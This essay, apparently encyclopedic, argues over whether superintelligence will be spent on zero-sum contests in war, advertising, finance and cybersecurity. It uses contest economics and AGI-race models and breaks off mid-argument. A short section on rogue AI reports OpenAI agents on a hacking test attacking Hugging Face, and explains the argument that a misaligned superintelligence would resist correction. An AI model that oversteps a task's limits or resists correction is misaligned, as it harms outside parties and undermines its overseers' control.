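# Superintelligence in the Service of War, Profit and Attention

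## What the concern is and where it comes from

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, and much of the public debate is about whether people could control it. The concern described here assumes that they can, and that the machines do exactly what their owners ask. Governments, companies and political movements already compete for territory, money and public attention, and they may use most of the new intelligence to compete harder. One side's gain in these contests is largely another's loss, so if all sides get smarter together, the result could be waste or harm instead of the shared benefit people had hoped for.

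Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), by which he means a machine that can go beyond its training about as well as a person can. In his 2018 essay *Instilling the Best of Human Values in AI*, he complained that much AI is about "spying, brainwashing, or killing". He described his alternative in a later podcast interview, Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. He would have a young AGI spend its time on teaching, medicine and making art with human artists, so that helping people is central to its training. He objects to the habit of training a system to make money and adding guardrails afterwards. He also wants the code and training data to be open, the machines to be spread among tens of thousands of owners around the world, and control to be decided by one vote per person. Goertzel leads SingularityNET,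 which builds networks of this sort, so he has a stake in the answer. He concedes that bad actors might take over an open network, and says nobody has a theory to settle whether that is worse than trusting a few powerful people. He argues that large companies don't already build such an AI because a firm that lives on advertising clicks has little use for one understanding enough to recognize that you would be better off not buying.

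Mo Gawdat, once chief business officer of Google X, the company's lab for speculative projects, uses nearly the same words. In Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he sorted most AI investment into four categories (killing, spying, gambling and selling) and added that people prefer to call the killing "defense". He gave no figures to support so broad a claim. He blames the morals of the people applying AI rather than the machines, because he considers intelligence a force that is neither good nor bad in itself. In The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he predicted 12 to 15 years of "human-induced dystopia using AI", with a clear slide from 2027 and something close to utopia afterwards. Political commentators have since taken up the same concern. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill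 us*, described AI as a new tool for super-rich people who had already wrecked much of the planet in pursuit of power and profit.

The question has become practical because the leading AI companies now openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can, as the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *The Problem* (2024). In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". Johnstone (2026) quoted him in *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems* and disagreed, arguing that the cruelty in the world does not come from a shortage of intelligence.

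Some people doubt the timetable. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that the labs have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many inventions away from it. One reader replied under the essay that in early 2026 the best models could not score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had solved it. Newport grants that millions of software developers every day use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The concern also extends to systems that fall short of superintelligence. Goertzel is more worried about the period between barely human-level AGI and superintelligence, because of what nasty people could do with the early systems.

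### The argument in four premises

Goertzel and Gawdat are complaining more than arguing. Turned into an argument, the concern has four premises.

1. Direction: AI serves those who control it.
2. Rivalry: the people who control it chiefly want to beat their rivals.
3. Cancellation: in these contests the added capability cancels out or does harm.
4. Persistence: superintelligence does not end the contests.

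The conclusion is that superintelligence will mostly bring waste or harm in place of shared benefit.

Neither Gawdat nor Goertzel holds all four claims. Gawdat rejects persistence outright. He expects rival powers to hand their decisions over to AI, because no human general could keep up with an opponent who had done so, and he thinks this will save humanity. Goertzel hopes that a compassionate superintelligence would look after people roughly as humans look after the squirrels in Yellowstone Park, letting them run their own lives but stepping in if a war broke out. Both men therefore hope the bad period will be temporary, which makes them less pessimistic than the full argument, even though their phrases express it best.

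### Rogue AI, crime and the race to build

Three other worries about AI overlap with this one enough that people often run them together.

The best-known concern is that AI will pursue goals of its own. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does and what its developers or users intend or would accept. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI was running agents on a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames the experimenters, who he says had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly, but OpenAI had not intended an attack. The same kind of gap could be fatal with a much more capable system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) lays out the usual reasoning that people find it hard to specify what they want, and that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep running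 and gather resources. On this reasoning, a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction and probably win. MIRI's researchers expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

The concern about contests involves the legitimate owners of AI, such as an army, a trading firm or an advertiser, openly doing what they exist to do. Crime by outsiders is a separate matter. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system designed to invent medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, a case that Swoboda and colleagues use to illustrate misuse. If a terrorist group did the same, it would be breaking the law, and every government would want to stop it. Gawdat also treats crime separately, and has his own term, "artificial criminal intelligence", for systems that criminals would build to break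 through security.

The race to build AI first is a separate concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines its danger as developers or states becoming more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems when they compete for strategic or economic advantage. For example, a company might skip half its safety tests because a competitor is launching next week. The harm in that case comes from a faulty product, while the concern about contests would remain even if every product worked.

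This last boundary is blurry, as Gawdat's interviews show. In what he calls the "first dilemma", anyone with wealth or power expects to lose it if a competitor leads in AI, so America races China and Google races OpenAI. He applies the same logic to using AI. Once one law firm adopts it, the others must follow or become irrelevant, and the same goes for generals. Building AI is one of many such contests, and the winner gets a better AI. The distinction between building and using AI is still useful, because an agreement to slow down the labs would do little about what armies and advertisers do with the AI they already have.

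Making AIs perfectly obedient wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose two insurers sell nearly the same policy, and each tells its obedient AI to win the other's customers. Both AIs run very effective campaigns. A year later, market shares are back where they began, and customers are paying for the advertising. Both AIs followed their instructions, so an engineer would find no misalignment to fix.

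*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that if AI agents are sufficiently aligned to their users, we should expect some mixture of cooperation and competition, "mirroring human society". AI could help resolve conflicts by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements and mediating. But the selfish motives that drive a conflict also give people a reason to adopt AI to gain an edge in it, and delegating to machines could make conflicts start faster and grow larger.

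Obedience is also a problem for Gawdat's happy ending, which depends on AI disobeying its owner. He imagines a general ordering an AI army to kill a million people, and the AI asking why anyone would be so stupid when it could settle things with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. If alignment researchers succeed in making AI do what its controllers want, they will have dealt with misalignment but also prevented this kind of refusal.

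### Moloch

The general idea behind the argument, that competition can lead everyone to an outcome nobody wants, is much older than today's AI. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a long essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, is its best-known statement among people who work on AI safety. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children. Scott Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for such situations, which he called multipolar traps.

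*Moloch*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Ruby and Ravid, quotes the core of Alexander's argument. Several parties compete for some quantity X, and they get a chance to give up something else they value for more of it. Those who make the trade prosper, and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, so their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off in absolute terms. Then another such chance comes up, and the process repeats until there is nothing left to trade away. In game theory, this is a bad Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing course while the others carry on.

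Liv Boeree, who explained the idea on the podcast Clearer Thinking, calls Moloch the god of unhealthy competition, or of negative-sum games, which leave the participants worse off as a group. Scientists applying for grants are a mild example. Each spends more time on applications because the others do, which takes time from research without increasing the total money available. Boeree gives a grimmer example, in which countries spend more and more on their militaries and have less left for their citizens. All of them would prefer an agreement to stop, but the incentives keep each one spending.

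Alexander's essay is awkward to cite in support of the full argument because of the remedy it proposes. He considered an authoritarian society that would shut out competition, and concluded that it would probably lose to unconstrained foreign rivals. His best hope was a "Gardener", an entity that optimizes for human values and can defeat Moloch. The essay supplies the mechanism behind cancellation, but this hope depends on persistence being false.

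AI Impacts, a research group, applied the idea to advanced AI in a 2024 wiki entry written mainly by Katja Grace, *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The entry examines the claim that advanced AI will create or worsen situations in which interacting agents bring about outcomes against their own interests, such as destructive arms races, and that this could threaten humanity. It also lists counterarguments, including that Grace and her co-authors know of no case where the outcome was that bad.

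The entry's most useful example is about shopping. Consumers don't currently have the attention to compare every price exactly, so a company has some room to treat its workers better than it must. If every shopper had an AI that found the lowest price, that room would disappear, and many workers would be worse off so that customers could save a little. This would happen even if nobody was malicious and the AI did exactly what the shopper wanted, because AI would make the competition more intense. Moloch requires competition so intense that anyone who refuses to make the sacrifice fails. Competition usually isn't that intense, and a good deal of ordinary decency may depend on that.

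The entry's second example is pesticides. A firm that voluntarily pays for a safer chemical may lose business to one that doesn't. If firms used AI to search for better products, competition would favor pesticides that work well, but also ones whose harm is hard to trace back to the company. Most of the damage falls on people who were never competing. The textbook Moloch story, in which the competitors ruin themselves, leaves those people out, but Goertzel's complaint about spying and brainwashing includes them. Armies and advertisers may gain nothing from their contests, but the people they watch, persuade or bomb can lose far more.

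### The charge of distraction

Some critics think that talking about superintelligence at all is part of the problem. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that the people building AI profit from predictions of catastrophe, which cast them as humanity's reluctant guardians. Meanwhile, he argues, attention drifts away from the algorithms that dictate Amazon warehouse workers' movements and the automated weapons that target Palestinian neighborhoods. His evidence comes largely from regulation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 mentioned labor and civil rights but placed its strongest requirements on the developers of very large models, and Britain set up a taskforce focused on extreme, hypothetical risks.

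*Mind the Gap* (2024) makes a military version of the complaint. It argues that policy debate about AI and weapons had narrowed to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This hid how armies were actually using AI, in surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets, where civilians' lives were already at stake.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to find out whether the distraction argument holds up. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to frame it around the future, and steers politicians toward laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. All this is then supposed to take attention from present harms. They found the causal links weak. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both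 the money and the fear, and more investment could pay for work on present problems too. Academics and politicians also signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, alongside the executives. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these very risks. That is worth knowing, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.)

In April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published a study on whether apocalyptic warnings crowd out concern about present harms. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants stayed highly concerned about current problems even after dramatic warnings.

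This is good evidence about individuals, but O'Sullivan's complaint is about governments, and a survey participant can hold two worries at once more easily than a ministry can fund two programs. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the matter as unresolved because the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in people's minds but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. O'Sullivan shows that the strictest rules went to the largest models, but he doesn't show that warehouse workers would have had better protection if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

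The criticism is weaker against the concern about contests than against the fear of rogue AI, because the concern's critics and proponents cite the same examples. Workplace surveillance and automated targeting are what Goertzel and Gawdat were complaining about. Anyone who fears what armies and advertisers will do with superintelligence has good reason to study what they do with AI now, if only because there is no better evidence. The criticism does apply to people who talk as though these uses will matter only once machines are smarter than we are.

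## Zero-sum contests and what happens when every side gets smarter

The premise that added capability cancels out or does harm is true of some contests but not others. Economists have terms for telling them apart, and a simple model of when extra intelligence leaves the rivals no better off.

The type of contest depends on the sum of everyone's gains and losses, measured against what each person would have had without it. In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the others lose, so the total is always zero. A negative-sum contest leaves the participants worse off as a group, because the effort spent or damage done outweighs any value created. A positive-sum activity, such as curing a disease or making a trade both sides want, leaves the people affected better off in total.

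Whether a contest is zero-sum can depend on whom you count. If two airlines start a price war and both lose money, it is negative-sum for them, but it may well be positive-sum once you include the passengers. The extra flights also make noise for people who live near the airport. That noise is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Some things stay scarce however rich everybody gets. Economic growth can't put every family in the top tenth, for example. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called these things positional goods, meaning that their value depends on having more of them than others do. Rank, status and military superiority are examples.

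Rivals can also use up a prize's value by spending to win it, which is called dissipation. If two companies each spend 30 on lobbying for a license worth 100, they have dissipated 60% of its value, and one of them gets nothing.

### Chess, lawsuits, patents and university places

Most real competitions are only partly zero-sum. Even in chess, which is about as close to zero-sum as real life gets, only the scoring is zero-sum. The players share one point per game, even if both get a better training program. Most people play because they enjoy it, so a game can leave both players better off. Two professionals who each spend an extra month preparing because the other does may both end up worse off.

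*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the economics, treats a lawsuit and a war as the same kind of problem. Two parties want a piece of land, and they spend money on lawyers or soldiers to get it. The lawsuit only decides who gets the land, so the legal fees make it negative-sum for the two parties. Other people may gain, because a ruling clarifies their rights and the threat of a lawsuit discourages land grabs. The contest is also useful because a party that values the land more will spend more and win more often. In the simplest model, a party that values it at least 2.4 times as much as its rival does better by fighting than by tossing a coin. Unfortunately, a party with cheaper lawyers also wins more often, even though the price of lawyers has nothing to do with who should have the land.

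A patent race looks similar to the companies in it. Two drug makers duplicate each other's research, and only one gets the patent. But patients get a drug, and they may get it years earlier. If AI made both laboratories twice as fast, each company's chance of winning would not change, but the drug would arrive sooner. Corchón concludes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidize a research contest.

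University admission is harder to judge. Applicants know how able they are and universities don't, so applicants prove it with grades, tests and activities that cost able people less effort. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, worked out what share of the benefit applicants burn up in proving themselves. For a standard family of cases, the share is

β / (β + σ)

where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived ability, and σ measures how quickly the cost of proving it falls with actual ability. In the textbook case both are 1, so applicants waste half the benefit. Competition makes it worse. With one place, evenly spread abilities and σ at 1, the wasted share is (N − 1)/N for N applicants, which is half for two applicants and 90% for ten. Extra places reduce it.

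The difficulty of the test doesn't appear in the formula. If the test gets easier for everyone, applicants do more to stand out, until they are wasting the same share as before. Frankel and Kartik apply this to the argument over shorter admissions tests, but it also applies to AI. An AI tutor that made preparation easier by the same proportion for everyone would leave the wasted share unchanged. A tutor that helped weak applicants most would increase that share, because it would lower σ. If σ fell from 1 to 0.5 while β stayed at 1, the wasted share would rise from a half to two-thirds.

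A related model, *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), treats AI in academic admissions as an externality. A professor who uses AI to increase a research assistant's output helps that assistant but makes every other applicant's record less impressive. As strong applications become more common, each one is less likely to win a place.

Admissions contests still do some good, because sorting people by ability lets employers invest more in those who will make the most of it. In Frankel and Kartik's model of a job market, the information is worth the effort spent producing it if abilities differ widely enough. If people are much alike, it would be better to treat them all the same. The model leaves out anything students learn while trying to impress a university, which would be a further benefit.

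### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980. In it, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. It works like a raffle where you can buy as many tickets as you like and you pay for them all even if you lose.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the two sides put in efforts x and y, and each unit of effort costs 1. The first side can expect to net

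100 × x/(x + y) − x

It should keep adding effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs. Calculus gives the gain from one more unit as 100y/(x + y)², so the first side stops when

100y/(x + y)² = 1

The rival faces the same condition with x and y swapped, so x and y must be equal. Replacing y with x gives 100/(4x) = 1, so x is 25. Each side spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100. That chance is worth 50, so each side expects to net 25.

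Neither side gains by changing its effort. If one side raised its effort to 36 while the other stayed at 25, its chance of winning would rise to 59%, but its expected net gain would fall from 25 to 23. Cutting its effort to 16 would also leave it with 23. So both stay at 25 and together use up half the prize, although they could have split it peacefully and kept 50 each.

If AI halves the first side's cost of effort, that side's condition becomes 100y/(x + y)² = ½, while the rival's is still 100x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x = 2y, and substituting back gives x = 44.4 and y = 22.2. The first side now wins two times out of three. It expects winnings of 66.7, pays 22.2 (44.4 units at half price) and nets 44.4. The rival expects 33.3, also pays 22.2 and nets 11.1.

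Total spending has fallen from 50 to 44.4 because the rival is discouraged and makes less effort. A one-sided contest is bad for the loser, but it wastes less than an even one.

The rival can get the same AI. Then both conditions have ½ on the right, so 100/(4x) = ½ and x is 50. Each side puts in twice the original effort at half the original cost per unit, so it still spends 25 and nets 25.

If adopting AI also costs each side 10, both end up worse off than before. The table shows each side's net payoff, with yours first and your rival's second.

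| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **You do not adopt** | 25 and 25 | 11.1 and 34.4 |
| **You adopt** | 34.4 and 11.1 | 15 and 15 |

If your rival doesn't adopt the AI, adopting it gets you 34.4 instead of 25. If your rival does, adopting it gets you 15 instead of 11.1. Your rival faces the same choice. Whatever the other does, each of you does better by adopting it, so you both end up at 15. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither of you has made a mistake, but you would both still have 25 if nobody had invented the AI.

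The price matters. Below 13.9 both sides buy the AI, between 13.9 and 19.4 only one does, and above 19.4 neither does. (These limits are the 25 − 11.1 you lose by falling behind and the 44.4 − 25 you gain by getting ahead.)

Better AI can make this worse. If it cuts the cost of effort to a fraction k of what it was, a lone adopter nets 100/(1 + k)² before paying for the AI, and the side without it nets 100k²/(1 + k)². With AI that cuts the cost to a tenth, those figures are 82.6 and 0.8. If both sides have it, each nets 25 again before paying for it, but with ten times the effort. Since a side without it would net only 0.8 against a rival that had it, each would pay up to 24.2 to keep up. At a price of 24, both would buy and each would be left with 1. The part of that price that covers chips, electricity and engineers' time is waste, but any profit the AI company makes is a transfer from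 the rivals to its shareholders.

### What the numbers depend on

The figures assume that both sides value the prize equally, know each other's costs, choose their effort once and at the same time, and care only about their average winnings. They also assume that neither side has a budget limit and that the two can't make a deal. Relaxing other assumptions can make AI look worse or better, depending on the assumption.

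Luck is one of them. In the more general version that Corchón describes, a number ε measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. At 0 the outcome is pure luck and nobody spends anything, while at 1 it is the contest above. Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 together spend 50ε. If AI raised ε from 0.5 to 1 by making good preparation count for more and luck for less, their total spending would double from 25 to 50, and both would be worse off even if the AI were free.

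More rivals also mean more waste. When ε is 1, n rivals spend a total of 100(n − 1)/n, so ten rivals spend 90 competing for a prize of 100 and net 1 each.

Repeating a contest can increase or reduce wasteful spending. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies rivals who fight a series of battles for one prize. When early wins keep their value, a lucky start discourages the other side, and both spend less. Spending approaches the full value of the prize in very long contests where no lead lasts, such as an industry in which each new technology wipes out the previous winner's advantage. This wasteful case is the relevant one for AI if leads there turn out to be short.

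The most important assumption is that effort affects nobody outside the contest. When both sides adopt AI at a price of 10, they lose 20 between them, and their total effort rises from 50 units to 100. If each of those 50 extra units is worth more than 0.4 to outsiders, society gains overall. That is quite plausible for two companies racing to find a drug. If the effort consists of spam or artillery fire, outsiders lose as well, and the total loss exceeds 20. Whether society gains or loses therefore depends on the effect on outsiders even when the rivals' efforts cancel out, and Tullock's model doesn't measure that effect.

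### Farmers, criminals and police

Tullock's model takes the number of contestants as given. In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Adair Turner (2018), a former head of Britain's financial regulator, considered how many people would join contests as machines took over other work. He imagined 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 can grow the same amount of food. In the usual story, the other 50 work in factories, and everyone gets cars and washing machines. In Turner's alternative, 25 become criminals and 25 become police who protect the farmers from them.

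There is no more food than before, and nobody is better off. Measured output still rises somewhat, because national accounts generally leave out crime and value public services such as the police at their cost. The example shows that productivity can double in the work people depend on without improving their lives. It can't show that this will happen, because Turner chose the new jobs himself.

He sees a good deal of similar work in a modern economy. His list includes cybercriminals and the experts who fight them, divorce lawyers, tax accountants and the officials who check them, much of advertising and financial trading, Bitcoin mining, lobbyists and rival political campaigns. In all of these, more talent on one side mostly offsets more talent on the other.

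Turner argues that automation will increase the share of work that is zero-sum. People want only so many washing machines, so when machines can build them more cheaply, fewer people make them. A lawyer, however, needs better research than the other side's. If AI finds precedents faster, both sides can do more research on each case, and Turner thinks there may be "literally no limit to how much processing power lawyers will use". The top lawyers may keep their jobs and incomes, while the farm and factory jobs disappear.

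In Tullock's model, the processing power each side uses grows without limit as its cost approaches zero, but each side still spends 25 on a prize of 100. In a divorce over a million dollars, cheap research would lead to far more research, but the two sides would still spend half a million dollars between them. Their spending would rise only if the couple were richer or research decided more of the outcome.

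Corchón's survey offers better support for Turner's other claim, about the share of work. In the basic model, people choose between productive work and a contest, and they keep entering the contest until a contestant nets no more than a worker earns. If the prize is 100 and productive work pays 4, there will be five contestants. If the pay falls to 1, there will be ten, and total spending on the contest will rise from 80 to 90. So automation pushes people into contests if it lowers what they can earn elsewhere. By the same reasoning, people would leave contests if AI made ordinary workers more valuable.

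Turner's evidence that this has already happened is thin. In a shorter version of the argument, Project Syndicate's *The Zero-Sum Economy*, he noted that finance and business services had grown from 15% to 18% of American jobs in 20 years. But that category includes plenty of useful work, such as running payroll, and he conceded that zero-sum work is inherently difficult to measure. He also used illustrative figures to calculate what a shift would do. If zero-sum work grew from 20% to 30% of the economy over 25 years, while every activity became 2% more productive each year, the output people benefit from would grow by only 1.46% a year, so people would still get richer, but more slowly.

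Turner also acknowledged that most activities, including education and fashion, are part creative and part zero-sum. He considered many zero-sum jobs admirable, including those of idealists who work for charities and think tanks. Others are necessary in a free society, since an election needs rival campaigns even if their spending cancels out. He counted much of his own career as zero-sum, and most people who write about policy for a living should probably do the same.

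The 100 farmers could instead each work half as long, without anyone becoming a criminal or a police officer. Turner recognized that people could take the benefits of automation as leisure, but he expected competition to absorb much of those benefits. People want status, and even someone who doesn't care about it must compete for a home in an attractive place if others are competing for one.

### Attack and defense in computer security

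Turner's most obvious example is the contest between cyber criminals and the experts who fight them. Both sides look for flaws in the same software and can use the same AI to do it, so at first sight their efforts should cancel out almost entirely.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adapts Tullock's contest to this case. AI makes the attacker's attacks stronger and also weakens the defender's own AI, for example by finding ways to evade its detection. Bono calls this second effect the adversarial discount. It grows as the defender invests more, because there is more defense to weaken.

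In a made-up example of his formula, the attacker has a weight of 0.2 and the defender 0.8, so the chance of a break-in is 20%. The defender then buys AI that quadruples its weight to 3.2, and the chance falls to 6%. The attacker also buys AI, which doubles its weight to 0.4 and raises the chance to 11%. If the attacker's AI also halves what the defender gained from AI, the defender's weight drops to 2 and the chance rises to 17%. Both sides have then paid for AI, and the defender is only slightly safer than before. Bono finds that under fairly mild conditions such a race settles down instead of escalating forever, though it may do so at a high level of spending.

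His main result is more hopeful. Organizations have many entry points, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops. Suppose defenders must divide a fixed amount of attention among ten of them. If they learn nothing about the other entry points from an alarm at one, the attacker's initial relative advantage is ten times what it would be with a single entry point. If they fully share the information from each alarm across all ten, the extra advantage disappears. Sharing even half the information reduces the multiple from ten to 1.8.

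Bono argues that defenders will therefore spend their money badly. A company that strengthens its defenses may only send the attacker to another company, which is a zero-sum gain. Sharing information about attacks helps all defenders, but each company gets only a small part of the benefit and so shares too little. This is an economic argument, as he says, and he did not derive it from a model with many defenders.

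The formula is less suited to repairing software flaws, because a correct repair keeps working without further effort. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers fix 40, attackers have only 60 left to find, whereas advertisers start each year's contest more or less from scratch. Bono considers defenders who use AI to attack their own systems and patch what they find. He thinks this would reduce the discount without removing it, because defenders have to make changes safely across many systems while attackers can adapt at once. New code also brings new flaws.

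Attackers have not kept up with the growth in published flaws in 2026, which gives some indication of who is winning. Newly published flaws receive an entry in a public catalog, called a CVE, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed that number by mid-November. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to be using in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published flaws increased by 45%. The newly exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of those published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help.

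Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, concluded that advanced AI is for now more likely to help defenders. The falling percentage is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It would fall if AI found thousands of flaws that no attacker would have bothered with, and the number of flaws in use still went up. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so some of the damage from 2026 won't be visible yet. They are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

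Google's researchers, who count differently, found a steeper rise, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch fixed, and attack people who haven't installed it. If so, a patch helps people who update quickly but endangers everyone else, at least for a while.

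After AI finds a flaw, someone still has to write a patch and users have to install it. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its project to search software with AI, but by Garrity's count only 126 had led to published CVEs by the summer. Anthropic's public ledger still held only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's deadline for disclosure.

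## Why those who control AI use it against rivals

The direction and rivalry premises together amount to the claim that companies and governments will use their AI chiefly to beat each other, rather than to help everyone. Four ordinary incentives push even decent people to do this.

### Four incentives

Taking something from a rival can be more profitable than creating something new. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on AI marketing and wins customers worth $3 million from another bank, on the same terms they had before. The first bank gains $2 million, but the two banks together lose $1 million. A hospital that spends $1 million on an AI for spotting infections might do patients $3 million worth of good but recover only $500,000 in fees. Economists call the investor's gain the private return and the gain to everyone, including the investor, the social return. An investor who considers only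 the private return will fund the marketing.

Fear of falling behind can also be stronger than hope of getting ahead. A small country might gain a few villages if it has better drones than its neighbor, but it might lose its independence if it has worse ones. It will buy drones even if it doesn't want the villages, and the neighbor, which can't be sure of its intentions, will buy some too. In the contest model with AI that halved the cost of effort, however, getting ahead raised a contestant's payoff by 19.4, while falling behind lowered it by only 13.9. The fear is strongest where a loser can't try again, as after a conquest or a bankruptcy.

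Those who don't use AI against their rivals lose money, users or power to those who do. If one of ten debt-collection agencies has an AI phone debtors as often as the law allows, and recovers more money that way, lenders send it more of their business. The other nine can copy it or shrink, and either way a growing share of debtors get the calls. This can happen even if the other nine owners hate the idea. But it depends on lenders favoring the agency that recovers more, and customers sometimes pay extra to deal with a company that behaves well.

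Finally, much of the harm falls on people outside the contest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) examines this for companies that put AI agents to work without checking the results. Checking might cost a company $1 million and prevent $5 million of damage to other people. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of that damage, it saves $500,000 by skipping the checks. Checking would save it money only if it had to pay for more than a fifth. Catalini and colleagues therefore want stricter liability and compulsory insurance. That could work on companies, but it is hard to see who would make an army pay for harm to the other side's civilians.

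These incentives explain why someone would use AI against a rival, but not how much of their AI they would use that way. Rivalry is also not harmful in itself, since a patent race can get patients a drug sooner.

### How much a rival's gain hurts

Catalini and colleagues also offer a formula for states. A state's security is its own AI capability minus some fraction or multiple of its rival's:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

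The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) measures how much a rival's capability hurts you. The table shows your security if both states start with a capability of 10 and one or both double it.

| ψ | Both at 10 | You at 20, rival at 10 | You at 10, rival at 20 | Both at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| **1** | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| **1.5** | −5 | 5 | −20 | −10 |

When ψ is 1, equal growth leaves both states' security at 0, where it started, and they lose whatever they spent on the extra capability. When ψ is 0.5, both end up more secure, but when it is 1.5, both end up less secure even if the growth was free.

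In every row, a state that doubles its own capability adds 10 to its security, whatever its rival does. A state with no rival would gain the same 10. So ψ determines how much of the building is wasted and how much the two states would gain from holding back together, but it doesn't make either state build faster.

Catalini and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes one when safety is included in the calculation. Suppose careful safety work reduces a state's capability by 10 units and makes a shared disaster less likely, which is worth 6 to each state. With ψ at 1, a state that does the work alone loses 4. If both do it, their relative positions stay the same and each gains 12. But a state that skips the work while its rival does it gains 16, so both skip it. Catalini and colleagues conclude that states in this position would cut safety to the lowest level they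 could tolerate. The researchers describe this part of the paper as a sketch, and they assumed the formula instead of estimating it from states' past behavior.

States probably don't value capability this way. The United States doesn't lose a unit of security whenever Britain gains one, so ψ must depend on who the other state is and on what the AI does. If China used AI to cure Alzheimer's disease, Americans would get the cure too, and ψ for that kind of capability would be negative. Weapons fit the formula best, but it puts no ceiling on their value, and a country that can already destroy any attacker isn't much safer with twice as many missiles. The formula suits a state with one main enemy and a mainly military use for AI, and it overstates the rivalry for other states.

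### The race to build general AI

Companies face a similar choice between speed and safety when they race to build AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two. Each firm believes being first is enormously valuable. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

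If more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do the winner more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

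A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. The winner's expected payoff is 60 − 80 = −20, while that of a firm that lets a rival win is −80. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, although they would all be better off if nobody built it.

The policy results depend on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few firms are racing. A firm can also benefit from committing to go slower if its rivals believe it, because they would then slow down too. A cautious government project could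 also lead firms to slow down.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derived all this from a model, without data on how real laboratories behave. An earlier model by one of the same authors, Polborn (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about adding competitors. In that model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. In both models, having a rival gives a firm a reason to take more risk. It is much less certain that additional rivals increase the risk further, or that merging companies would improve safety.

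For states, there is an argument that racing isn't even selfishly sensible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, first set out the view they reject. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. That is another prisoner's dilemma, so both race and end up with 2. (Only the order of the numbers matters.)

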